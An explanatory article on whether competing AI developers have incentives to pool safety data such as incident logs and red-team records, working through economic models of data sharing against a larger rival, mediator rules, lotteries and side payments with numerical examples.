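# Incentives for competing firms to pool safety data when a rival holds more data

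## What are the firms deciding, and why is it hard?

Firms that sell similar products tend to run into similar failures, and each keeps its own records of them. If competing firms pool those records, each can prevent harm that it would otherwise have learned about from an accident, but each also helps its competitors build a better product. Economists and computer scientists study this trade-off as data sharing between competitors, or as "coopetition" (cooperation between competing firms). Most of their models describe online shops, advertisers or taxi companies, so we can only infer how their theorems apply to AI developers. The same is true of measurements from other industries.

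In a hypothetical example, two small AI developers, A and B, and a larger one, C, sell similar customer-service assistants. A has recorded 40 distinct ways these assistants go wrong, such as giving a customer false legal advice about a refund. B has recorded 40 others. C has many more users and has recorded 100, including 70 of the 80 that A and B have recorded between them. A's assistant will keep making the mistakes in B's log until A's own customers run into them.

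*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews with industry and government leaders, reports that in practice, when one organisation finds a failure or attack, others often don't learn of it until it recurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, similarly reports that developers have detailed logs of their own systems' failures but know little about anyone else's. A and B could close part of this gap by pooling their logs. It is less clear whether they would want to, and whether C's larger log would make them more or less willing.

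### What the records contain

Safety data are records that help a firm prevent harm from its product. They include incidents, near misses, red-team results and signs of misuse. A competitor could use each of these differently.

An incident record describes a harm that occurred, including what the user asked, what the system did, and perhaps what fixed it. A competitor that receives the record can check its own product for the same fault, but it can also mention the incident to a customer both firms want. A near-miss record describes the same sort of fault without the harm and is just as useful for prevention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes voluntary sharing among firms from formal reporting of incidents to an authority. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026),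 near misses and other early warnings mostly fall below the threshold for formal reporting and are better suited to voluntary channels. Whether a firm shares those records therefore depends mostly on its own incentives.

Red-team data record the attacks testers tried on a system and how it responded. They are probably the easiest kind of safety data to reuse, because a recipient can run the same attacks on its own model or train the model to resist them. But they also show which attacks work against the sender's model, and may reveal what that model can do. Signs of misuse, such as the habits of a group that uses a chatbot to prepare cyberattacks, help a recipient spot the same group on its own service. They reveal less to a competitor about the sender's product, so a firm should be more willing to share them. This ranking is an inference from what the records contain, and nobody has measured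 it.

The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange this kind of information, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and safety protocols. Under the agreement, members may use the material to build evaluations, improve safeguards or generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but only for safety and security, a restriction that would be pointless if the material had no commercial use.

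### Why more knowledge can mean less profit

When A gives B its 40 records, A still has them. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call such goods nonrival. If one person eats a kilogram of rice, nobody else can, but any number of firms can train on the same driving data at once. In their example of self-driving cars, a little data may be enough to train a car to brake in an emergency, and much more may train it to handle motorway traffic. Data from Uber's cars could improve Tesla's software too. If only knowledge mattered, every firm should have every record.

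A's profit also depends on how customers compare its product with B's. When B improves, A can lose sales even if its own product is no worse than before. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms may hoard data because they fear that a better-informed competitor will displace them, although wider use of the data would benefit society.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models a firm's profit as its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a customer who visits the firm buys something. Having more data raises a firm's precision and market share, but its market share falls when other firms have more data.

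Pooling data can raise the firms' total sales while reducing those of the firm that brought more data. Suppose 300 customers divide themselves between two firms in proportion to precision. The firm with more data makes a sale on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 40 per cent, so the first gets 200 visitors and 160 sales, and the second 100 visitors and 40 sales. If they pool everything, both reach 84 per cent, and each gets 150 visitors and 126 sales. Total sales rise from 200 to 252, but the firm that brought more data loses 34 of its own. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, the firms' combined profit is highest when all of them share everything. Each firm, however, receives only its own profit.

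*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that more data for safety training, including red-team data, leads to fewer accidents and lower costs. A firm's profit falls when its competitors' costs fall, and it falls faster when substitutability is higher, meaning that customers more readily swap one firm's product for another's. The paper examines how much firms will invest in safety, not whether they will pool data, but under its assumptions a record that helps a competitor avoid an accident also lowers that competitor's costs. It is less clear how far this holds for records of rare or shared disasters.

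An older literature on "information sharing in oligopoly" (a market with few sellers) studies a different question. Each firm has a private estimate of something uncertain, such as demand or its own costs, and the firms consider exchanging estimates before they set output or prices. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, proved that when firms choose output and the unknown is demand, there is never a mutual incentive for all of them to pool estimates unless they can then collude. Pooling makes the firms expand and cut back together, which reduces the gain from knowing more, and a firm with much better estimates will not give up its advantage. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, found that two firms with substitute products do best to share their demand estimates if they compete on price and to conceal them if they compete on output. Gal-Or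 (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that both incentives reverse when the unknown is each firm's own cost. Raith (1996), in *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, fitted nearly all of these results into one model. As Currarini and Feri summarise it in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, sharing gives firms more precise information about their market and also changes how closely their actions move together. In that literature, the exchange does not improve anyone's product. In the model of Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, firms share data to improve products or cut costs, "not to reduce uncertainty", and the older conclusions do not carry over. Clarke's theorem is therefore not evidence that AI developers will withhold incident records.

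### What the firms can choose

Firms can share data in several ways. The table shows how many distinct failures A, B and C would each know about under the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Partial sharing: A and B swap 10 records each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One-way transfer: A gives B everything and gets nothing | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Full pooling by A and B | 80 | 80 | 100 |
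| Full pooling by all three | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Colin-Mourre and colleagues write the whole range of possible sharing arrangements as a grid of fractions. Each entry is the portion of one firm's dataset that goes to one other firm, from none to all of it. The portions can differ, so A could give B half its records, receive a tenth of B's, and give C nothing. Even three firms have six fractions to negotiate.

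It would be strange for A to accept the one-way transfer on its own, but it makes sense as part of a larger bargain. A might give B its records on one group of customers in return for B's records on another. Or the two firms might agree to a lottery over who gives and who receives, in which each expects to gain before the draw. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020), the founding paper on pooling data against a competitor that has more, builds its rules partly from such transfers.

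Whether C is in the pool matters as much as what A and B exchange. C may be an outside rival, a competitor that has more data but is not in the pool. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz call such a firm "an Amazon" and assume that it already knows what every customer wants. A and B don't need C's consent to share data, but C competes for the same customers whatever they decide, so some of the customers that B wins with A's data may come from C rather than from A.

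C may instead be a prospective member, in which case the difficulty is getting it to join. In the last row of the table, A and B each learn of 70 more failures, while C learns of only 10 and gives up its lead of 60 over each of them. C would want something in return, or would want to share only part of its data. Tsoy and Konstantinov, like Colin-Mourre and colleagues, study pools whose members hold different amounts of data. It is easy to confuse the case where C is a prospective member with the case where it is an outside rival, since both involve "a bigger competitor", but the reasons for pooling against C don't show that C itself should pool.

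### The mediator and its two constraints

A and B could swap files, but each would then see everything it received, and more selective arrangements would be hard to keep to. For example, if they wanted to share only the records about failures that neither can handle alone, someone would have to look at both logs to identify them.

In the models, a mediator, which is a trusted party or protocol, receives the firms' data and decides what each firm gets back. For Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, the mediator could be a service provider or a cryptographic protocol that the firms run themselves, such as one for federated learning, which trains a model on several firms' data without moving the raw records. Colin-Mourre and colleagues describe a central entity that copies every dataset and returns to each firm the number of records that the contract prescribes. The Frontier Model Forum does part of this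 work by supplying a confidential channel and rules on how information is used. A mediator in the formal sense also applies a rule, fixed in advance, about who learns what. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also assume that firms hand over true data, which is a strong assumption when the data is a log of a firm's own failures.

The mediator cannot control what the firms do next. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) stresses that in this whole class of problems, the designer influences the players by choosing what information to give them and cannot force an outcome. Two conditions follow for any pooling rule.

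The first is the obedience constraint, which economists also call incentive compatibility. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's mediator sends each firm a recommended action rather than data, and following the recommendation must be each firm's best choice, provided the other firm follows its own. If the operator of the pool tells B to block a certain kind of request without showing B the record from A that prompted the advice, B will weigh the advice against its own records. If those records are still strong evidence against blocking, B will ignore the advice, and a rule that relied on B's compliance won't work as planned.

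The participation constraint, or individual rationality, applies earlier, when the firms decide whether to join. Each firm must expect to earn at least as much by joining as it would if no data were shared. In the calculation with 300 customers, full pooling fails this test because the firm with more data would go from 160 sales to 126.

The no-sharing payoff can be defined in several ways. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz mainly treat it as the profit a firm would make in ordinary competition without the pool. They also allow a harsher definition, in which the other firm punishes a refusal by competing as damagingly as it can, and a looser one that includes outside factors such as the firm's size and customer base. A firm with a lower no-sharing payoff will accept worse terms for joining the pool.

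Gradwohl and Tennenholtz call a rule optimal if, among the rules that meet both constraints, it gives the pool's members the highest combined profit. Harm to customers counts only to the extent that it loses a member sales, so an optimal rule can still leave a firm unaware of a failure that its competitor knows how to prevent. The outside rival, C, complicates the participation test in particular, because it takes customers from A and B whether or not they share, which lowers both of the profits that each firm compares.

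## What does a data-richer outside rival change for two smaller firms?

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz built their model partly to find out how an outside rival, C, changes the case for pooling. In its simplest version, C lowers A and B's profits more when they keep their data separate than when they pool it, which gives them a stronger reason to pool. This is a mathematical result about a stylised market, and it comes from how customers divide themselves among the firms that can serve them.

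### The model

The firms in the model make recommendations, like an online shop that shows each visitor a single product or an advertiser that picks a single advertisement. Each customer has a type, which determines the one product they want. A firm can win the customer only by offering that product. If several firms offer it, the customer picks one of them at random, with equal chances. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz compare this to "satisficing", in which people settle for any option that is good enough. A firm earns 1 if the customer chooses it and 0 if not, so when *k* firms offer the right product, each expects to earn 1/*k*.

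The model holds prices and costs fixed, so a single number can represent the profit on a sale. Some customers can still be worth more than others. If sales to one type bring in twice the usual profit, one can treat that type as twice as common and leave the rest of the analysis unchanged. But the model cannot represent a customer who is worth more to A than to B.

Each small firm's data sort customers into groups, so when a customer arrives, the firm learns the customer's group but not their type within it. The other small firm's data sort the same customers differently. In the simplest version, the two firms have jointly complete data, meaning that their combined data are enough to determine the right offer for every customer. The outside rival, C, knows every customer's type from the start.

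A and B first decide whether to use the mediator. If either declines, both earn their no-sharing payoffs. If both accept, a customer arrives, each firm learns what its own data reveal, and the mediator sends A and B their recommendations. All the firms then make their offers at the same time and the customer chooses. C makes the right offer to every customer, whatever A and B do, because only the right offer earns it anything, and it always does.

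The data in this model concern the customer who has just arrived. Colin-Mourre and colleagues point out that such models describe firms sharing real-time market signals, whereas their own model describes firms exchanging training data before they meet any customers. A log of past incidents looks more like training data. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz have AI in mind as well as shops. They argue that fine-tuning, the further training that makes a general model useful for a particular task, is likely to need proprietary data scattered among competitors, and that incentives to share are therefore a major obstacle. But they analyse a simple recommendation system.

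### Two digits and four types of customer

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's introductory example has two products, numbered 0 and 1, and four types of customer, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Types 00 and 11 want product 0, and types 01 and 10 want product 1. A sees only the first digit of a customer's label, B sees only the second, and C sees both. The example uses variables for the group sizes. Suppose that out of every 100 customers, 55 are of type 00, 20 of type 01, 20 of type 10 and 5 of type 11, which satisfies the example's conditions.

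Acting on its own, A sees a 0 for 75 customers, of whom 55 want product 0 and 20 want product 1. Offering them product 0 gets A at least 27.5 sales, even if B offers it too and takes half, while offering product 1 gets A at most 20. So A offers product 0 whatever it expects B to do. Of the 25 customers for whom A sees a 1, 20 want product 1, so by the same reasoning A offers them product 1. B's position is symmetric, so each firm offers the product whose number matches the digit it sees, and it does the same when C is in the market.

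At least one small firm makes the right offer to most customers. Both do for type 00, only B does for type 01, and only A does for type 10. Both fail with type 11, because each sees a 1 and offers product 1 to a customer who wants product 0.

Without C, each small firm makes 47.5 sales per 100 customers, 27.5 to type 00 and 20 to the type that it alone gets right, for a profit of 0.475 per customer. If A and B pool all their data, both make the right offer every time and each earns 0.5 per customer.

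The whole gain comes from the five customers of type 11, who previously bought nothing. Pooling also changes who serves types 01 and 10, but those changes cancel out. B used to make all 20 sales to type 01 and now loses 10 of them to A, but it gains 10 sales to type 10 that A used to make.

A mediator could therefore do just as well by telling the firms when a customer is of type 11 and otherwise saying nothing. If A sees a 1 and hears nothing, it can infer that the customer is of type 10, but it would have offered that customer product 1 anyway. Each firm again earns 0.5 under this narrower rule.

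C's arrival changes all of these figures. A and B now split the 55 customers of type 00 with C, which gives each firm 18.3 sales. Each small firm also splits evenly with C the 20 customers whom it gets right and the other small firm doesn't, which gives it 10 more sales. C gets all the customers of type 11.

| Profit per customer | A and B each, without C | A and B each, with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|
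| No sharing | 0.475 | 0.283 | 0.433 |
| Mediator reveals only type 11 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Full pooling | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

C reduces what each small firm earns by 0.192 if they stay apart and by 0.167 if they pool fully. C's presence therefore doubles each firm's gain from full pooling, from 0.025 to 0.05. But even with full pooling, A and B earn much less than they would apart in a market without C.

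Once C arrives, the narrower rule no longer matches full pooling. It adds 0.017 to each firm's profit, a third of what full pooling adds. The other two thirds of the gain from full pooling come from types 01 and 10, where sharing made no difference to the pair's total profit before C arrived.

### Why the second right offer is worth something

Without C, B makes the right offer to a customer of type 01 and is certain of the sale. If A learns what the customer wants and makes the same offer, the customer still buys from one of them, so A may take the sale from B, but the pair's total sales don't increase.

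With C in the market, B wins the sale half the time if A does not make the right offer. If A makes it too, the customer chooses among three firms, and the chance that A or B wins the sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The additional 1/6 comes out of C's share. The table shows the effect on A and B's combined sales for each type of customer.

| Type | Customers | Which small firms get it right alone | Pair's sales without C: apart, then pooled | Pair's sales with C: apart, then pooled |
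|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 55 | Both | 55, then 55 | 36.7, then 36.7 |
| 01 | 20 | B | 20, then 20 | 10, then 13.3 |
| 10 | 20 | A | 20, then 20 | 10, then 13.3 |
| 11 | 5 | Neither | 0, then 5 | 0, then 3.3 |
| All | 100 | | 95, then 100 | 56.7, then 66.7 |

The outside rival also reduces how much one small firm loses by helping the other. Without C, B loses half a sale to A by telling it about a type 01 customer. With C, B's chance of the sale falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while A's rises from zero to 1/3, so A gains twice as much as B loses.

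B still won't tell A about the type 01 customers for nothing, because B's sales would fall from 28.3 to 25 per 100 customers. But if A tells B about type 10 in return, each firm loses 3.3 sales and gains 6.7. Such a swap leaves both firms better off unless one of them shares data on at least twice as many customers as it learns about. Here the two groups are the same size, so full pooling suits both firms. When the groups differ enough, the firm with more to lose will refuse full pooling, and the firms will need a different rule.

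Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove a more general version for any number of products and types. In this part of the model, A and B together can earn at most 2/3 per customer when C is in the market. If their data are jointly complete and neither would earn more than 1/3 without sharing, full pooling is the only arrangement that achieves this maximum. Without C the maximum is 1, and the pair achieves it whenever at least one of them makes the right offer to each customer, so full pooling can be one of several optimal arrangements.

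The same calculation applies to larger pools. When *k* small firms make the right offer against C, one of them wins the sale with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 1/2 for one firm, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for four. Each new member takes less from C than the one before and reduces each existing member's share. For a pool of *n* small firms with jointly complete data, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that full pooling meets both the participation and obedience constraints and is optimal if and only if no member would earn more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the market's profit without sharing. A pool of nine could therefore share everything only if no member would earn more than a tenth of that profit without sharing.

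C also changes what pooling does for customers. Without C, five customers in every 100 buy something only because A and B pooled. When C is in the market, all 100 already get the right offer from C, so pooling only moves ten sales from C to A and B. Taken literally, this means that C strengthens the firms' motive to pool while removing the benefit to customers.

That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to safety data, because it relies on customers being able to recognise the right offer and choose a firm that makes it. Someone who asks A's assistant about a refund can't tell beforehand that it will give false legal advice, and they don't benefit from C having already fixed the same fault. If A learns of the fault from B, that customer is better off, even though C already knew about it.

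### How customers choose

The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 depends on customers choosing evenly among all the firms that make the right offer. A larger firm may well be better known, so suppose instead that customers pick C four times as often as they pick either small firm. The pair would then win the sale one time in five if one of them made the right offer, and one time in three if both did. B would lose 1/30 of a sale by helping A, while A would gain 1/6, five times as much. An uneven split in C's favour does not weaken the mechanism and may strengthen it.

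This effect would disappear if customers chose differently. Suppose that half of all customers always go to C, and the other half, perhaps hospitals whose privacy rules exclude C, choose only between A and B. If only B makes the right offer, it wins all of the second half. If A makes it too, they split that half. The pair's chance of the sale stays at 1/2 either way, so C loses nothing and B loses exactly as much as A gains, just as it would if C did not exist. Both cases are calculations from altered assumptions, not results that Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove. They suggest that C's size matters less than where a small firm's new customers come from. Pooling is attractive if those customers come mostly from C, but C's presence does little to encourage it if they come mostly from the other small firm.

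*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) also divides customers equally, but only among the firms that tie for the most accurate predictions overall, and the other firms get none. In one of its examples, two firms that exchange data and leave out a third get half the market each. If they include the third firm, each of the three gets a third of the market. A and B can't keep half the market each by leaving C out, because C already has the data it needs.

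Tang and colleagues prove that in this kind of market there is always some exchange of data that no group of firms would want to leave to trade only among themselves. If customers instead respond gradually to differences in accuracy, such an exchange may not exist. Even a small improvement then wins a firm some customers, so it may accept a deal in which it gives much more data than it gets, and such deals can break up any larger arrangement. So a pool that looks stable when firms split customers equally may be unstable when customers choose in other ways.

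The incentive to pool also depends on how close A and B can get to C. In the two-digit example, pooling makes them as good as C for every customer, which is a lot to expect of two small firms. In the earlier example of the three AI developers, A and B would still lack 30 of the failures in C's log after pooling. If customers judged each firm request by request, as in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, A and B could win a share of the requests they had learned to handle. If customers all went to the firm with the best overall record, as in Tang and colleagues' market, going from 40 known failures to 80 would win A and B no customers. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also study pools whose combined data leave gaps, and find that an outside rival can sometimes discourage sharing in that case.

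### Prices and the rival's response

Fixed prices suit the model's original setting, where an advertiser wants a click or a shop wants to match a customer with a product. They also protect the gains from pooling, since A and B make more sales without cutting their prices. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*, drop the fixed-price assumption in a market with two firms and no outside rival. In their model, data reveal how strongly a customer prefers one firm to the other, and a firm that knows this can offer the customer a personal price. If the firms share everything, they compete harder for each customer and their profits fall, but sharing data about only selected customers can raise their profits without leaving any customer worse off.

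In *Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023), one firm knows every customer's preferences and the other knows none. Here too, handing over all the data harms the firms, but selling the data on some customers can raise both firms' profits, and for some groups of customers it does so even if the seller charges nothing. In both papers, firms use the data to set prices rather than to find out what customers want, so the papers do not refute the earlier result, but they show that the case for full pooling is weaker where better-informed firms compete by cutting prices.

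Besides fixed prices and true data, the model assumes that C never responds to the pool. C is passive because it cannot lower its price, improve its product or buy more data, and its best offer is the same whether or not A and B share. Colin-Mourre and colleagues treat outside firms in much the same way. Their formula for market share gives outside firms a fixed attractiveness, so these firms can lose customers when the pool's members improve but cannot act to win them back.

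*Digital Ecosystems and Data Regulation* (Rhodes, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) studies a large firm that does respond. This firm is an "ecosystem", a company such as Google that sells many products and uses data from one to improve the others. In each market it competes with a different specialised firm. If the specialised firms form a cooperative to share data, each firm's sales produce data that improve the other members' products. The ecosystem then has a new reason to cut its prices, because winning a customer keeps that customer's data from the cooperative.

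Rhodes and colleagues prove that these price cuts can leave the cooperative's members worse off than if they had never shared. When all the markets are alike and members exchange data for free, the cooperative benefits them only if they hold a large enough share of their markets. That share must be more than half if the benefit from shared data rises in proportion to the amount of data. Small firms have the most to learn from each other, but in these conditions they are also the most likely to lose by pooling.

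The specialised firms sell in separate markets and don't compete with one another, so this is not a direct test of Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's result. But the ecosystem's response requires only that the ecosystem can change its prices and that the pool's data come from its members' sales. Neither condition holds in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, where prices are fixed and firms have all their data before the pool begins. AI developers can change their prices, and they learn about many failures from their own users. If C wins some of A's and B's users with a price cut, it also slows the growth of the logs that A and B are pooling.

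## Which pooling rule works when one firm has more to lose?

Full pooling suited both small firms in the two-digit example because each would share data on as many customers as it learned about. Now suppose that of every 100 customers, 60 are type 00, 29 are type 01, 8 are type 10 and 3 are type 11. A still sees only the first digit and B only the second, and each still does best alone by offering the product that matches its digit. But B now gets 29 customers right that A gets wrong, while A gets only 8 right that B gets wrong.

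With C in the market, B makes 34.5 sales per 100 customers without sharing, and A makes 24. Full pooling would give each of them 33.3. Their combined sales would rise from 58.5 to 66.7, but B would lose 1.2 sales, so it refuses. If C is not in the market, B makes 59 sales without sharing and A makes 38. Full pooling would give each of them 50, so B would lose 9.

If no money changes hands, B will join only if the mediator withholds from A some of what B knows, so the pooling rule must specify how much to withhold.

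### Setting the odds

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz solve this for jointly complete data. Let *v* be the stronger firm's no-sharing payoff per customer, which here is B's. With C in the market, their mediator applies a threshold rule and prescribes full pooling if *v* is at most 1/3. If *v* is higher, it switches to a randomised rule. The stronger firm always learns the right offer, and for each customer who arrives, the mediator draws a lot to decide whether the weaker firm learns it too. If not, the weaker firm makes its own best guess, so the arrangement for that customer is a one-way transfer. The probability of full pooling is

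(3 − 6*v* − *a*) / (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the chance that the weaker firm's own best guess is right.

To derive the formula, let *x* be the share of customers to whom both small firms make the right offer. Only B, of the two, makes the right offer to the rest. Against C, B earns 1/3 on each customer in the first group and 1/2 on each in the second, or 1/2 − *x*/6 on average. A earns *x*/3. Their combined profit is 1/2 + *x*/6, which rises with *x*, while B's own profit falls. B's profit reaches *v* when *x* = 3 − 6*v*, so B will accept no higher *x*. A already guesses right for a share *a* of all customers, so the lottery has to supply *x* − *a* from the remaining 1 − *a*. Dividing *x* − *a* by 1 − *a*, with *x* = 3 − 6*v*, gives the formula.

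This assumes that no customers are left whom only A gets right, which is always true under an optimal rule. As in the earlier two-digit example, both firms gain if A shares what it knows about one such customer in exchange for what B knows about a customer whom only B gets right. They should keep making these swaps until one firm has nothing left to offer.

In the example, A guesses right for the 60 customers of type 00 and the 8 of type 10, so *a* is 0.68. With *v* at 0.345, the probability of full pooling is 0.25/0.32, or 78 per cent. On average, A guesses right for 25 of the 32 customers it would otherwise have got wrong. Both firms then make the right offer to 93 customers in 100, and only B makes it to the other 7. B makes 34.5 sales, the same number as before, and A's sales rise from 24 to 31.

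Without C, B makes a whole sale when it alone is right and half a sale when both firms are right, so its profit is 1 − *x*/2. The cut-off for full pooling becomes 1/2. Above that cut-off, the probability of full pooling is (2 − 2*v* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), which in the example is 0.14/0.32, or 44 per cent.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *v* at which the rule prescribes full pooling | 0.500 | 0.333 |
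| No-sharing payoffs: A, B | 0.380, 0.590 | 0.240, 0.345 |
| Probability of full pooling | 44% | 78% |
| Payoffs under the rule: A, B | 0.410, 0.590 | 0.310, 0.345 |

The odds rise when C arrives because B loses much less by helping A. Suppose B learned everything and A learned nothing. Without C, B would make 66 sales per 100 customers, 7 more than with no sharing. B then loses half a sale for each customer it helps A with, so it can help with 14 before it does worse than with no sharing. With C, B would gain only 4.2 sales from learning everything, but it would lose only a sixth of a sale for each customer it helps with, so it can help with 25.

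Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that these rules meet both the participation and obedience constraints and that no other rule that meets them gives the pair a higher total. A has reason to follow the mediator's recommendations even though it doesn't know how each draw came out. A recommendation that differs from A's own guess must be right, and one that matches it makes that guess more likely to be right than before. For example, A sees a 0 for 89 customers in 100, and 60 of those 89 (67 per cent) want product 0. With C in the market, when the mediator also recommends product 0 to A for one of these customers, the recommendation is right about 90 per cent of the time.

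The rule can fail if B's no-sharing payoff is too high. In this example, with C in the market, B can earn at most 0.387 under any rule, which happens when B learns everything and A learns nothing. If B could earn 0.40 without sharing, perhaps because of a loyal customer base that the model leaves out, it would not join under any rule. This can't happen when the no-sharing payoffs come from ordinary competition within the model, because a mediator could always recommend what each firm would have done without sharing.

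The draws also need to be frequent. An online shop can draw separately for each customer, so its results will stay close to the average. Two AI developers that exchange their incident logs once might draw only once. B would then make 33.3 sales per 100 customers if the draw chose full pooling, and A would make 22.7 if it chose the one-way transfer, in each case fewer than the firm made alone. Both firms would accept the lottery beforehand, but the loser would want to back out, so they would need a binding contract.

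A pool could avoid the draw by giving A a fixed portion of the data. Colin-Mourre and colleagues use such a rule for training data. The firm that declares the most data receives everything, and each of the others receives just enough to keep its precision in the same ratio to the leader's as before. In the earlier example with 300 customers, the firms made sales on 80 and 40 per cent of visits, and full pooling raised both rates to 84. Under this rule the rates would be 84 and 42 per cent, and visitors would still divide two to one, so sales would rise from 160 to 168 at the larger firm and from 40 to 42 at the smaller. Under full pooling, the larger firm lost 34 sales.

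### Why the stronger firm gains nothing

B ends up with exactly its no-sharing payoff, which fits a general result. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove (Theorem 5) that, with C in the market and jointly complete data, every optimal rule either lets both small firms learn everything or lets just one do so, and that firm earns no more than it would have without sharing.

Suppose a rule left B with 35 sales per 100 customers, half a sale above its no-sharing payoff. The mediator could then help A with three more customers. B would lose half a sale and A would gain one, so their total would rise. The mediator can improve any rule that leaves B a surplus in this way, until the surplus is gone or A knows everything.

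But the optimal rule maximises the pair's combined profit, and B has no reason to want that. If the mediator revealed only type 11 customers, each small firm would gain one sale per 100 customers, and B would have 35.5. B would prefer this to the optimal rule, even though the pair would make five fewer sales in total.

B could do better still by bargaining over the lottery's probabilities. If the probability of full pooling were 1 in 8 instead of 78 per cent, B would make 38 sales and A would make 24, the same number A makes without sharing. Any probability between those two satisfies both participation constraints, but each firm prefers a different one, and the theorem doesn't determine which they would agree on.

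Without C, raising B's share conflicts less with raising total sales, because the total is 100 as long as each customer gets the right offer from at least one firm. The rule that reveals only type 11 then gives B 60.5 sales and A 39.5, which is optimal and leaves both firms better off.

A firm that is indifferent may not join, since lawyers and staff time cost money. If joining cost B the profit on one sale per 100 customers, the probability of full pooling would have to fall from 78 to 59 per cent. B would also have a reason to exaggerate its no-sharing payoff, because a higher *v* means that A learns less. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's mediator knows *v*, but a real operator would probably have to estimate it from figures that B supplies.

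### Paying the stronger firm instead

The lottery gets B to agree by withholding some information from A. For 7 customers in 100, A makes the wrong offer even though the mediator knows the right one. In a shop, A would lose a few sales. If the data were incident records, A might leave faults unfixed that B already knew how to fix. This risk is an inference from the rule, but it is a good reason to prefer another way of compensating B.

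Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that when the two firms' data is jointly complete and C is in the market, the weaker firm can pay the stronger one *v* − 1/3, and both can then pool everything. In the example, the payment equals the profit on 1.2 sales per 100 customers. B again ends up with the equivalent of 34.5 sales, while A keeps 32.2 instead of the 31 it got from the lottery. A would gain from pooling at any payment below the equivalent of 9.3 sales, so it could pay B more and both would gain.

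Without C, the payment would have to be *v* − 1/2, or 9 sales, which would leave A with 41, the same as it gets from the lottery. In that case, the firms profit no more with a payment than with the lottery, but A makes the right offer to every customer.

*Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the difference. In its model, a seller knows which of two actions is right and can sell this information to a competitor. When the buyer acts correctly, the seller loses a fixed multiple, τ, of what the buyer gains. If τ is 1 or more, the seller does best to sell nothing, because the buyer will pay at most what the information is worth to it, which is no more than the seller would lose.

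The same ratio, τ, can be calculated for the two-digit market once B knows everything. Without C, if B tells A about a customer, B loses as much as A gains, so τ is 1 and there is nothing to gain from a deal. Adding C lowers B's loss to half of A's gain, so τ falls to 1/2 and, on this reading, a sale becomes worthwhile.

Even when τ is below 1, the seller may not know how much the buyer needs the information. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the buyer is 60 per cent sure of the right action, and a 60 per cent chance that it is 80 per cent sure of the same action. Full information is worth 0.4 to the less certain buyer and 0.2 to the more certain one. If the seller loses nothing when the buyer improves, it should charge 0.2 and sell to either. If τ is 1/2, the seller earns more by charging 0.4, so the more certain buyer goes without the information and is still wrong one time in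 five.

Falconer and colleagues prove more generally that stronger competition never increases the seller's profit from selling information or the buyer's overall chance of acting correctly. So side payments make pooling easier, but they don't guarantee that the data reach every firm that could use them. Payments may also help where a mediator can't check what firms report. According to *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), once payments are allowed, the need to keep reports truthful no longer constrains the best design for the players.

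### More than two small firms

The cut-off for full pooling is 1/(*n* + 1) with *n* small firms, so adding a third small firm lowers it from 1/3 to 1/4. The new firm also lowers what the others earn without sharing, because it competes with them whether or not it joins the pool. Whether it makes full pooling easier depends on whose data it duplicates.

Suppose a third small firm, D, enters the example and sees the first digit, as A does. B would then make 29.5 sales per 100 customers without sharing and 25 with full pooling. It would lose 4.5 sales by pooling, compared with 1.2 before D arrived, because it would now be giving its knowledge of type 01 to two competitors.

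If D sees the second digit instead, as B does, then B and D each make 24.7 sales without sharing and A makes 19. Each would make 25 with full pooling, so all three gain without a lottery or a payment. B has less to lose because D already competes for the type 01 customers. These figures are calculations from the model's assumptions, not separate theorems. They suggest that pooling is easiest when no member alone holds a large and valuable part of the data.

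A larger pool also gives firms more chances to stay out and benefit from what others disclose. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) studies a platform that must prevent this partial participation. When firms would otherwise stay out, the platform supplements the pool with outside information and adds random noise to the shared data.

### When the pooled data leave gaps

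So far, A and B could determine the right offer for every customer from their combined data, but often they won't be able to. Suppose they can identify a group of 100 customers from the pooled data but can't tell them apart, and 62 of them want one product while 38 want another. C still knows what each customer wants.

If A and B both offer the more popular product, each makes a third of 62 sales, or 20.7, for a total of 41.3. If they make different offers, one makes 31 sales and the other 19, for a higher total of 50. But the firm with 19 sales could make 20.7 by switching to the popular product, so it will ignore a mediator that recommends different offers.

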